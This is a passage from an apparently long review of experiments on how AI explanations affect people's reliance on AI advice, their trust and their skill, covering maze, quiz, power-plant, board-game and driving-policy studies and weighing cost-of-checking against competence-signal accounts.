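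Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took effort, even though 98% of participants could apply it correctly when asked. Side-by-side videos spare people this effort by showing the old and new policies together, which may be partly why that contrast worked in the gridworld. The tasks also differed. Predicting a move requires knowing what the agent does everywhere, including where it has not changed, while judging an update requires knowing only what changed. The participants who found contrastive trees no easier were already the better readers of such trees, because the researchers had excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions.

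## Mazes and the cost of checking an explanation

The contrastive trees that Narayanan and colleagues tested didn't save readers effort or improve their performance. The main account of why explanations sometimes stop people from accepting an agent's mistakes, but often don't, is also based on effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh, mostly without noticing, whether checking a suggestion is worth the effort. An explanation helps if it makes checking easy.

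### When checking pays

Someone who receives a suggestion from an AI can accept it or get to work, either by solving the problem herself or by using the explanation to verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues take from behavioural economics the idea that people choose the strategy with the best balance of reward and effort. They don't write this as a formula, but a simple version shows how it works. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, a right answer is worth B, and checking always uncovers the truth but takes effort worth c. Accepting blindly earns p·B on average and checking earns B − c, so checking pays when

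c < (1 − p)·B.

If an AI is right 80% of the time and each right answer earns a 50-cent bonus, checking an answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the bonus is one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent.

An explanation changes what people do only if checking with it takes less effort than this limit and solving the problem without it takes more. If the problem is easy, people catch the mistakes anyway. If the explanation takes about as long to check as the problem takes to solve, they accept the suggestion with or without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments failed for the second reason. To check a written argument about a passage, for instance, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question.

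The formula also implies that people will check a more reliable agent less, because each check is less likely to find anything.

### Five maze experiments

The researchers tested the idea with mazes, whose difficulty they could adjust. Online participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one the path from the start reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as steps ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully could catch every mistake. Participants learned whether their answers were right during practice but not in the main rounds.

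| What the researchers varied | People | Effect on accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with a highlighted path or none | 340 | No clear change in small and medium mazes; odds 5.7 times lower with the path in large mazes |
| Highlighted path or the same path in words | 340 | Odds about 5 times lower with the highlighted path, in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the error was, in large mazes | 286 | Nobody accepted a wrong answer if the path turned blue at the wall |
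| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, in large mazes | 114 | Odds 2.5 times lower with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people gave up to get an explanation | 76 | Not measured |

The second and third experiments reused participants from earlier ones, so there were 731 people in total. The odds are the number of wrong suggestions a person accepts for each one she rejects. The paper reports its estimates without a unit, but their sizes fit log-odds, and the table converts them on that assumption. Someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions when no path is shown would accept about 15% if her odds fell by a factor of 5.7.

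The small mazes (10 by 10 squares) were so easy that the path saved little work. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), it saved a lot of work, and people who saw it also chose the right exit more often overall. The researchers expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, and the estimate was in that direction, but it was too uncertain to confirm one.

In the bonus experiment, raising the reward fifty-fold reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than highlighting the path did. The highlighted path cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of almost 12. Paying people to be careful therefore seems less effective than making answers easier to check, at least with sums this small.

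In the last experiment, participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer rose or fell after each of five choices until it was close to the amount that made both options equally good to the person. People gave up about 17 credits more for the explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more (roughly two cents) for a highlighted path than for written steps. These results support the claim that people value explanations that save effort, but they do not show that the same people would have caught more mistakes.

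Mazes are an unusually favourable case because the highlighted path is a complete proof. If it reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. Few explanations of real systems work like this, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they chose "perfect" explanations on purpose. The blue path is a more extreme case because it marks the point where a suggested path breaks the rules. Software that can do this could also refuse to suggest that path, so the result mainly shows that people reject an answer they know is wrong. Only 15 people saw the blue path, and each saw about three wrong suggestions.

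The researchers also disclose two earlier preregistered studies that asked questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both far short of the planned number of participants because the predicted effects did not appear to be large. They think this happened because people could skim five paragraphs almost as easily as one, so the version meant to be hard was little harder. That is plausible and fits their account, but the results supported the account only after the researchers changed the task.

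### An explanation as a sign of competence

A rival account is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention two studies that point this way. In a 1978 experiment, people were more likely to let someone go ahead of them at a photocopier if that person gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. In 2019, researchers found that uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

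The written steps in the mazes are a fair test of whether explaining alone makes an AI seem competent, because they look like an explanation but are tedious to check. If it did, people should have accepted more wrong answers with the written steps than with no explanation, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference at any size of maze. The test is less decisive than it sounds, because a list of directions is not an impressive piece of reasoning, and the researchers had removed everything they could that might affect trust, including any name for the AI or statement of its accuracy. Subtracting their separate estimates for the medium mazes also suggests that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high with the written steps as with no explanation, though that difference could easily be chance.

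In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) give stronger support for the rival account. They noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI alone would have done even better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0% and people with the AI's help 74.6%. In that setting, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice raises their score.

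Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which the AI was about as good as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and kept about 100 per condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short argument for the AI's answer to the logic questions.

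The explanations did not significantly improve average accuracy over the confidence figure alone on any task. With the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the figure alone and 88% when the AI's answer also came with an explanation. But with the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

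The book reviews were an exception. The explanation improved people's accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious ones.

These results partly fit the cost-benefit account. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of those judging reviews had used them to check the AI, but only 2% of those answering logic questions, where following an argument takes real effort. But when the AI was wrong, people given explanations did worse than people given none. This suggests that unchecked explanations can still persuade, because people who simply ignored explanations that were too hard to check should have done as well as those who had none.

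The explanation may have persuaded people through its content, however, because the argument for a wrong answer was written to make that answer sound right. No group received an empty explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a plausible argument from the effect of having any explanation at all. If merely having an explanation raises trust, developers would have to leave some out, but if one-sided arguments are the problem, it may be enough to also show the case against the answer.

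Bansal and colleagues tried something close to this. When the AI was unsure, their display also highlighted the evidence for the AI's second choice. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

### Knowing when to doubt but having nothing better

A confidence figure takes almost no effort to read, so on the cost-benefit account people should use it even when they skip longer explanations. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) compared confidence figures with explanations in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Participants saw a person's age, occupation and other details from a 1994 census and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own prediction and an AI model's. The model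 was right in 75% of the cases they saw, and participants on their own were right in 65%.

In the first experiment, 72 people worked in eight groups of nine. Those who saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it would be right, took its prediction much more often when the confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. This difference was significant (p < .001), and it also held when people had to decide whether to use the model before seeing its prediction, which is how Miller recommends measuring trust.

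Yet their final predictions were no more accurate. Where the model was unsure, people were usually unsure too, and even when a low confidence figure rightly led them to doubt the model, their own guesses were no better. The reconnaissance robot's confidence figures did improve decisions, probably because a teammate who doubted the robot could put on protective gear that worked against every threat.

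Nine more people saw a bar chart of how much each detail had pushed the model toward one prediction or the other. They used the model about as much when it was unsure as when it was sure, and their use did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the prediction (p = .66). They could have spotted the model's uncertainty by adding up the bars on each side and noticing that they nearly cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in AI didn't know to do this and looked only at whether the longest bars made sense. Marital status often had the longest bar, which seems sensible whether the model is sure or not.

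With nine people in each group, this result can't establish that such charts never help, and it counts only weakly against both accounts. The charts did not make people accept more of the model's predictions overall, as they should have if people took them as a sign of competence. They were also not hard to read, but the people who read them apparently missed the part that mattered. An explanation can therefore be easy to read and still hard to check if people don't know what a warning looks like.

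### Explanations written by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these explanations in a preregistered experiment. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions that had two possible answers each. They had help from a made-up model called Theta, whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance using real systems. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to sources, both or neither. The supporting detail argues that the answer is true and need not describe how the model reached it, but nine of the 16 people the team interviewed took such text as an at least partly faithful description of that process.

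The last two columns below are calculated from the rates in the first two. The final column assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers at those same rates if the model were right nine times out of ten.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Right decisions, model right 50% of the time | Right decisions, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
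| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People who saw only the answers accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept both more often, while sources made them accept right answers more often and wrong ones less often. If the model were very accurate, explanations would still lead to more right decisions than sources, because there would be few wrong answers to catch.

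Explanations also made people more confident. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, people rated their confidence at 4.92 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.47 with one.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One argued that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. People accepted the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent (p = .002). The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the cost-benefit account predicts this result, because a reader can catch such an error without looking anything up.

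Clicking on a source takes more effort. People spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked and one minute when they didn't, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. Those who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% for those who saw links but didn't click. Careful people may click more, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links.

Participants' comments also support the competence-signal account. Several wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they went against Theta when it gave none. That habit could not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because Theta was right half the time whether or not it gave sources. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

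### Quiz teams and their AI teammates

People in these experiments had little experience of the system and little reason to care. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) studied experienced trivia players in a setting they took seriously. Nine teams, with 23 players among them, competed in 24 games and drafted teammates from 16 AI agents built on language models. In one kind of question, an agent could buzz in and answer by itself, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. The players could mute an agent for the rest of the game. In the other kind, the players agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence figures and explanations, and could change their answer.

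Muting is a blind choice about whether to delegate. Eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. But the researchers estimate that 73% of the muting came later than the best moment, which teams could have identified only by knowing the rest of the game. Teams kept unreliable agents for too long even though they heard each wrong answer immediately.

The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers, after advice, were right 81.7% of the time. They missed an agent's right answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up a right answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one agent repeated a player's mistake and the other had the right answer, players stuck with the mistake in 64.5% of 31 cases.

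The researchers found that the features of an explanation that best predicted a right answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. The players tended to choose explanations that quoted the question or resembled its wording. Those features are easier to notice, which fits the cost-benefit account, but the finding fits the competence-signal account equally well, since a quotation can make an explanation look competent. Players switched away from wrong answers about 12% more often when explanations pointed to specific clues in the question.

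Gor and colleagues state that their study is observational and can't establish causes. They did not vary the explanations, so an agent that understood a question may have both answered it correctly and explained it well, and the quotations may have had no effect. They also tested 57 features one at a time, and about three would look significant by chance alone. Every team saw explanations with every piece of advice, so the study can't show whether explanations changed how much or how wisely players relied on the agents. It also can't show whether players were following an explanation or an answer that already sounded right to them.

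### When the mistake appears many moves later

The maze AI was a script, Bansal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used classifiers, which sort cases into a few categories, and the two most recent studies used language models to answer questions. Each answer was right or wrong by itself, and people could usually find out which with some effort. None of these systems steered a character, a car or a robot through a series of moves.

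The results probably carry over best to agents that give advice one decision at a time, such as the reconnaissance robot or the route planner. The planner's short reason made checking easier by identifying which hazard to look up. The age of the report made checking harder again, either by overloading people or just by puzzling them.

An agent's explanation is harder to check when the agent plans ahead. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare their mazes to chess, where the AI would suggest a move and explain it with a sequence of moves that might follow. That sequence doesn't prove the move is good, because the opponent can play something else. If the opponent has 30 possible replies at each of the next three turns, a person who wanted to be certain about a plan would have to consider 27,000 sequences, and the explanation shows one. Explanations of a car's lane change have the same limitation,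 because other drivers may box the car in a minute later.

For such an agent, the cost-benefit account predicts that most explanations will make little difference. Checking them takes more effort than it is worth, so people will accept good and bad moves about as often as they would without an explanation. Higher stakes will help only if they are high enough to justify a long check. The only other remedy under this account is to show people the distant mistake directly. The side-by-side demonstrations in "Judging whether an updated agent got better or worse" did this by playing both policies through to the end of a game, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' highlighted path did it by showing the whole route at once. Both methods depend on a simulator or map that accurately shows what comes next.

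The competence-signal account predicts a worse outcome. An explanation should raise people's reliance on strong and weak agents alike, and nothing will correct their impression in time, because a move's consequences arrive late and are hard to trace back to it. Even the quiz players, who heard every mistake immediately, were mostly slow to mute a bad teammate.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by planting mistakes that cause damage 20 moves later and comparing people who get no explanation, one that is hard to check, or one that is easy to check. Under both accounts, the easy-to-check explanation could help. The hard-to-check explanation should change nothing if only effort matters, but it should make people accept more mistakes if they take it as a sign of competence. The two mechanisms can also work together, since the effort required may determine whether a person checks,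 and the look of the explanation may determine what she does if she doesn't. The results of Bansal and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues fit this combination better than the cost-benefit account alone. If the combination is right, fluent explanations would be a particular risk with agents that few people can check.

Someone other than the user could also do the checking. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that qualified experts should test and certify what AI systems do instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations. When an agent's mistakes take many moves to appear, a few testers could play out thousands of games and report the results. They would do this work once, so users would not each have to check every move. But users could not learn from a certificate of average performance which of the agent's next moves to doubt.

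## Learning a task from an agent that explains itself

A user could learn how good an agent is from a certificate of its average performance, but to decide whether to rely on the agent, she also needs to know how good she is herself. The people who trained gridworld agents in the study by Solomon and colleagues had to make this comparison when they chose who would play the last game. An agent that helps people while they learn can make the comparison harder, because someone who does well with help may attribute her success to her own skill. If the agent explains its advice, though, she may really learn from it.

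### Running a power plant with and without an expert

In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to run a simulated nuclear power plant without telling them the goals, which were to produce as much energy as possible and keep the plant stable. Participants had 30 minutes to work out the goals and the rules. They could choose from 12 actions, such as moving the reactor's rods or adding water to the steam generator. Some mistakes wrecked the plant and restarted the simulation.

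Eleven people worked alone, 22 could consult a talking computer program, and 22 could consult a humanoid robot that sat beside them. Both helpers used the same policy, a decision tree that had learned through reinforcement learning to run the plant expertly. Participants first picked an action. They could then ask the helper what it would do and why, and either keep their choice or switch.

When asked why, the helper gave one condition from its path through the tree, such as the water level in the steam generator being 25 or lower. For half of the assisted participants, it named the most important condition it had not yet mentioned. For the other half, it named a condition that separated its choice from the participant's.

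After the training, everyone ran the plant for another 10 minutes, trying to get the best result. They then took a written test on the goals and rules. In some questions they had to predict the result of an action in a given plant state, which shows whether they could apply what they had learned to new cases.

In every assisted group, people who asked for advice most often dropped their own choice for the helper's. When the helper gave the contrasting kind of reason, people switched in 65% of cases with the robot and 47% with the computer (p = .038). The kind of reason made no difference to what people knew at the end.

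The self-taught group took more actions, produced more energy and wrecked the plant more often during training than any assisted group. In the 10-minute assessment, they did about as well as the others. On the written test, they scored significantly higher than three of the four assisted groups, mainly because of their scores on the scenarios.

### Whether following the expert paid

Matarese and colleagues conclude that following the helper seems to be the best strategy for the score, but leaves people less able to generalise. The scores don't support the first claim, because the self-taught group produced the most energy in training and did no worse in the assessment. The claim is still reasonable for any single move, since the helper was an expert and the participants were beginners.

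The way the simulation counted energy may explain this. Total energy was

E = Σₜ Pₜ / 360,

where Pₜ is the reactor's power at step t, and each action moved the simulation forward by one step. A person who acts quickly therefore gets more steps to add up. Someone who takes 180 actions at an average power of 600 produces 300 units, while someone who takes 120 better actions at an average power of 800 produces only 267. People who asked questions had to wait for spoken answers, and they were slower than the self-taught group even when they asked nothing. Following the helper may have improved their moves and still lowered their total.

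The difference in speed also makes the learning result harder to interpret. The self-taught group may have learned more because they made more mistakes, as the paper's title suggests, or because they had more practice. The researchers acknowledge that fixing the number of steps instead of the time might have changed the result.

The groups were also small. The people who used the computer took part in Germany and everyone else in Italy, so the robot groups are the fairer comparison. According to the paper's results section, the self-taught group scored significantly higher than only one of the robot groups.

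The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, because every assisted person could ask for both. A group that received only advice could have shown whether the explanations reduced the harm, increased it or made no difference.

### Novices who all thought they had improved

In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had people watch an expert play a game with different amounts of explanation. The participants were novices at Connect 4, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, or at Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to set a spacecraft down gently. Each person played two practice games and three scored games, watched the expert, and then played three more scored games. The expert was a trained agent, but the researchers did not tell participants this, to keep their opinions of AI from affecting the results.

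The explanations linked a move to something that matters for winning, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". To choose the sentence, the researchers trained a network that turns game positions and sentences into points in one shared space. Training minimises the average of

(‖s − e‖ − y)²,

where s is the point for a position, e is the point for a sentence, and y is 0 if the two belong together and 1 if they don't. Matching pairs end up close together, and the software shows the sentence nearest to the current position. On test data it picked the right sentence about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in Lunar Lander.

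The table shows how much people's average reward per move changed after they watched the expert. The two games use different scales, and each group had 15 people.

| What people got while watching | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The expert's next move | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The move and its value compared with other moves | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Reasons that were always correct | +0.256 | not tested |
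| Reasons picked by the software | +0.215 | −0.043 |
| The software's reasons, only the urgent ones | not tested | +0.034 |
| The software's reasons, repeated steps merged | not tested | +0.100 |
| The software's reasons, urgent only and merged | not tested | +0.156 |

In Connect 4, only the people who received reasons improved. In Lunar Lander, the full list of reasons did not help, probably because the same ones came up at almost every moment. Only people whose list was both filtered and merged did significantly better than those who received no explanation.

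Professional Go players also seem to have learned little from watching moves alone. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), they did not change their strategy after seeing the program AlphaGo beat a top player. They began to make better decisions only when open-source programs let them see an AI's reasoning. These programs also gave them a strong opponent to practise against, so seeing the reasoning may not fully explain the improvement.

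The Connect 4 result has a weakness, because the score rewarded the same things the explanations mentioned. A move earned 10 points for winning, 5 for blocking an opponent's win, and 1 each for taking the centre or making three in a row. Someone who had just read several times that the centre is good could score more points without winning more games, and the researchers compared points rather than wins. This matters less in Lunar Lander, which used the game's standard score.

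At the end, participants rated their agreement with the statement that their play had improved after they watched the expert and saw the expert's reasoning. People in every group tended to agree, including those whose scores had not risen. Das and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one leading statement that mentions reasoning some participants never saw. Still, people's ratings did not show which explanations had worked, as with the Ms. Pac-Man explanations that Towers and colleagues tested.

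### Trust in the agent, belief in oneself and skill

An agent that explains itself can raise a person's trust in the agent, her confidence in her own skill, and her actual skill. All three may rise together, for example when she follows good advice, wins, and remembers why the advice was good. But one can also change without the others, and measuring only her score while the agent is helping doesn't show which has changed.

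Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, measured skill and self-belief separately. In their main comparison, 111 people finished a game of Othello from a set position with help from a chatbot coach, and 100 people did so alone. Othello players place discs to flip their opponent's, and whoever has the most discs at the end wins. The researchers gave the coach the best next move each time, so its advice was reliable. The coach named the move or discussed the position, depending on what the player asked. Everyone then played from two similar positions alone.

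With the coach, people finished with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for those without it (p < .001). They also rated their success higher, at 3.14 out of 7 against 2.01, which matched their better results. In the later games without the coach, they had only 0.25 more discs per game than the others, which could easily be chance (p = .55). Yet they rated their success higher, at 2.95 against 2.51 (p = .007). The difference in ratings is small, but it suggests that people kept some of the confidence they had gained in the assisted game.

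Playing alone can correct this, at least for some people. One player asked the coach for every move, won with 33 discs and rated her success at 6 out of 7. She averaged 24 discs in the games without help and lowered her rating to 1. Another player argued with the coach about strategy and never asked for a move. He lost the assisted game badly and called the coach unhelpful, but tied for the best score in the study when playing alone. The researchers chose these two players as extreme cases, so their results show only that someone who trusts the coach more can learn less from it.

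The pattern is weaker across the whole group. People who asked for the answer more often did better with the coach (a correlation of .375) and worse without it (−.222). People who explained their own thinking more often did better without it (.358). Li and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Players who already paid close attention to the board may have had more thoughts to share.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found a similar gap between what people thought of an agent and what they learned from it. Participants practised chess puzzles with an agent that corrected their wrong moves. Depending on the group, the agent gave no reason, an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") or a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). On later puzzles without help, people who had been given useful reasons scored higher than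 those given empty ones (p = .024), but not significantly higher than those given none. Satisfaction with the agent did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .851). The researchers wrote the reasons themselves, and before the analysis they discarded 44% of the test attempts, including all unfinished ones, so the scores may leave out the people who learned least.

### Knowing about overreliance without stopping it

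People may also rely too much on an expert while judging themselves correctly. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a study by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of more than 200 chess-club students over 12 weeks of training. All the students used software that alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move at any time.

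The students with the button played better in training but improved by 30% over the programme, while the others improved by 64%. Those with the button knew they were relying on it too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, so part of the gap may come from less practice, as in the power-plant experiment. The harm came from requests on problems that were hard but within the student's reach, and requests on very easy or very hard problems made little difference.

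Both groups received explanations. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the software, every student who missed the best move at a flagged position saw it afterwards with an explanation. The button gave students the move, the idea behind it and a likely continuation before they had tried to find it. The experiment therefore suggests that people learn more from an explanation after trying a problem than from one that replaces the attempt. In "Mazes and the cost of checking an explanation", explanations helped when they saved people effort, but learners may need to make some of that effort themselves.

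### Telling harmful reliance from sensible reliance

In all these experiments the agents' advice was good, so people who trusted it were not overtrusting the agent. Whether their reliance did harm depends on what they will later have to do without it. Suppose that relying on an agent adds g points to a person's score while the agent is available, and that it takes away l points from what she could later score alone, compared with practising by herself. If the agent is unavailable for a share q of the time, relying on it pays when

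(1 − q)·g > q·l, or q < g / (g + l).

If g is 6 and l is 2, relying on the agent is worthwhile unless it misses more than three quarters of the time. A person who must take over when the agent fails needs a stricter rule, because a lost point may matter far more in an emergency.

In the Othello study, the coach added 5.7 discs while it was available, and people who had used it did no worse afterwards than people who had practised alone. These rough estimates suggest that relying on the coach was sensible on average, at least over a single session. The chess experiment gives better evidence of harm because it lasted 12 weeks and assigned the button at random, but it had no group without any help.

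In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles alone, then with or without a helper, then alone again. The helper was always right but gave no reasons. Each hint revealed where one object belonged and used up points, and the researchers varied how many. People who had used the helper did worse in the final phase than in the middle one, while the others did better. When hints used up few points, people tended to use more of them and to improve less than people without a helper, but the evidence for both differences was weak (p < .10 in one-sided tests).

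An experiment to test explanations would need this sequence and four randomly assigned groups: no agent, advice alone, advice with reasons, and reasons given only after the person has made an attempt. Everyone should make the same number of moves, so that slower people don't get less practice. Before the last solo phase, participants should predict their own score and the score the agent would get in the same games. Comparing both predictions with the real scores would show whether people had misjudged the agent or themselves. When people do better with the agent, their reliance on it is harmful if they improve less in solo play than the group without one, and sensible if they improve just as much.

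In a final round, the agent could return and make a few planted mistakes. Someone who learned the game might notice mistakes that someone who only learned to follow the expert might accept. This would connect learning to trust, because a person may need some skill of her own to judge when an agent's advice is wrong. The power-plant trainees who had worked alone were better at predicting what an action would do, but nobody tested whether they were better at catching a bad suggestion.

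## How experience and first impressions change the effect

Besides skill at a task, a person's technical background and first impression of an agent could change how much an explanation raises their trust, and whether it should. Some people can read a program or have studied AI, and some have just watched the agent crash before it explains anything.

### A car that crashed in the first video

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, varied both the first impression and the explanation. They recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each a one-minute video of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. In one version the car reached a finish line, and in the other it ended by crashing into another car. The same policy drove the car in both versions.

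Participants then watched four short clips and predicted after each what the car would do next, choosing from five options. They answered the same four questions again, this time with an explanation of the policy. The policy was a decision tree three levels deep. Each participant saw it either as a tree, as a paragraph of text, as a simplified and indented version of that text, or as a short program of if-else statements. All four forms contained the whole policy. At the end, participants rated the agent on usefulness, ease of use, trust, their intention to use it, and their general attitude, for example whether using it would be pleasant.

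People who had seen the car crash had a worse attitude toward the agent than people who had seen it succeed (p < .05). But they did not find the agent significantly less useful or harder to use, and they predicted the car's actions about as well. According to the paper's abstract, watching a crash can affect the perception and usefulness of the explanation, but the results clearly support only the effect on attitude.

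The crash may have lowered trust too. Tambwekar and Gombolay's first analysis strongly suggested that it did, but they drew no firm conclusion because the trust ratings did not meet an assumption of the test. A test that uses only the order of the ratings would have avoided this problem. They used such a test to compare the four forms of explanation and found that none had a significant effect on trust.

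Because the policy was the same, it is tempting to call the worse attitude unfair. But a crash is real evidence about a policy. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often the car gets through a minute safely. After seeing s successes in n tries, a standard estimate of its chance of success is

(s + 1) / (n + 2),

which gives two thirds after one success and one third after one crash. If the car really succeeds 90% of the time, the people who saw it succeed are closer to the truth. If it succeeds 40% of the time, those who saw the crash are closer. Tambwekar and Gombolay do not report how often the policy crashed, so we can't tell which group judged it better.

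The groups' attitudes differed despite the explanation, and the paper reports no form of explanation that reduced the difference. The explanation should have narrowed it, because anyone who fully understood the policy could have predicted when the car would crash without seeing it happen.

Findings differ on how early failures affect judgement. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a similar study by Vered and colleagues, which explained single moves instead of a whole policy. Participants in that study made less accurate decisions if they had first seen the agent fail. Early success can also mislead people. In the four-room gridworld, people who had watched the agent succeed seldom predicted that it would fail when starting from a new room.

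### The form people liked and the form that worked

To measure how much an explanation helped, Tambwekar and Gombolay combined people's predictions with their confidence in them:

score = Σ cₐ δₐ − Σ c_b δ_b, summed over the four questions.

Here δ is +1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The subscripts b and a mean before and after the explanation. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.8 before the explanation and right with a confidence of 0.6 after it gains 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 points on that question.

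The tree worked best. People who saw it made between 1.1 and 1.3 more correct predictions out of four than people who saw either kind of text. On a scale from −8 to 8, they also scored about 2.5 points higher than people who saw the simplified text, while people who saw the program scored about 1.4 points higher than the simplified-text group. Yet people rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program.

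The ratings are weak evidence of usefulness for another reason. Participants rated whether the "explainable agent" would improve their performance, but they had no work to do with it, so they may have rated how pleasant the explanation was to read. One person who had seen the program called it "functionally useless" for the task.

People with more computing experience gave ratings that matched their results more closely. The text had a smaller lead over the program in their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and attitude. They also did relatively better at predicting with the tree and the program than with the simplified text. But only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, about a dozen for each form of explanation, and they rated their own experience on a four-point scale.

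The tree also helped beginners. Four in five participants had no computing experience, and the tree's average lead over the text was more than one question out of four. Even if the experienced minority had gained all four questions from the tree, that would not account for the whole lead, so the others must have gained something too. So most of the people who did better with the tree were probably beginners, who tended to prefer the text.

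### Numbers that impressed people with and without AI training

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, found a case in which training made people more receptive to an explanation they could not use. They compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course, who had already sat exams on reinforcement learning, with 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI.

Participants imagined they were explorers trapped on another planet and watched videos of three robots trying to fetch them food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots took the same steps, and each succeeded once and failed once. They differed only in their displays. One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one showed a row of numbers.

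The numbers were the robot's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each possible action. If the row was 1.2, 3.4, 0.8, 2.9 and the second number belonged to moving right, the robot would move right, because 3.4 is the highest value. The numbers do not show why moving right is worth more, for example because a boulder is coming from the left. Participants could not even use the numbers to predict a move, because nobody had told them what the numbers were or which action each belonged to.

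Participants ranked the three robots on five questions and explained their rankings in writing. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. The two groups differed mainly in how they ranked the other two.

| Which robot ranked higher, the one that announced its moves or the one that showed numbers | AI students | People without AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Announced moves (p = .002) | Announced moves (p < .001) |
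| Friendly | Announced moves (p < .001) | Announced moves (p < .001) |
| Intelligent | Numbers (p = .011) | No significant preference |
| Confidence in its ability | No significant preference (p = .869) | Announced moves (p = .014) |
| Deserves a second chance | No significant preference (p = .902) | Announced moves (p = .003) |

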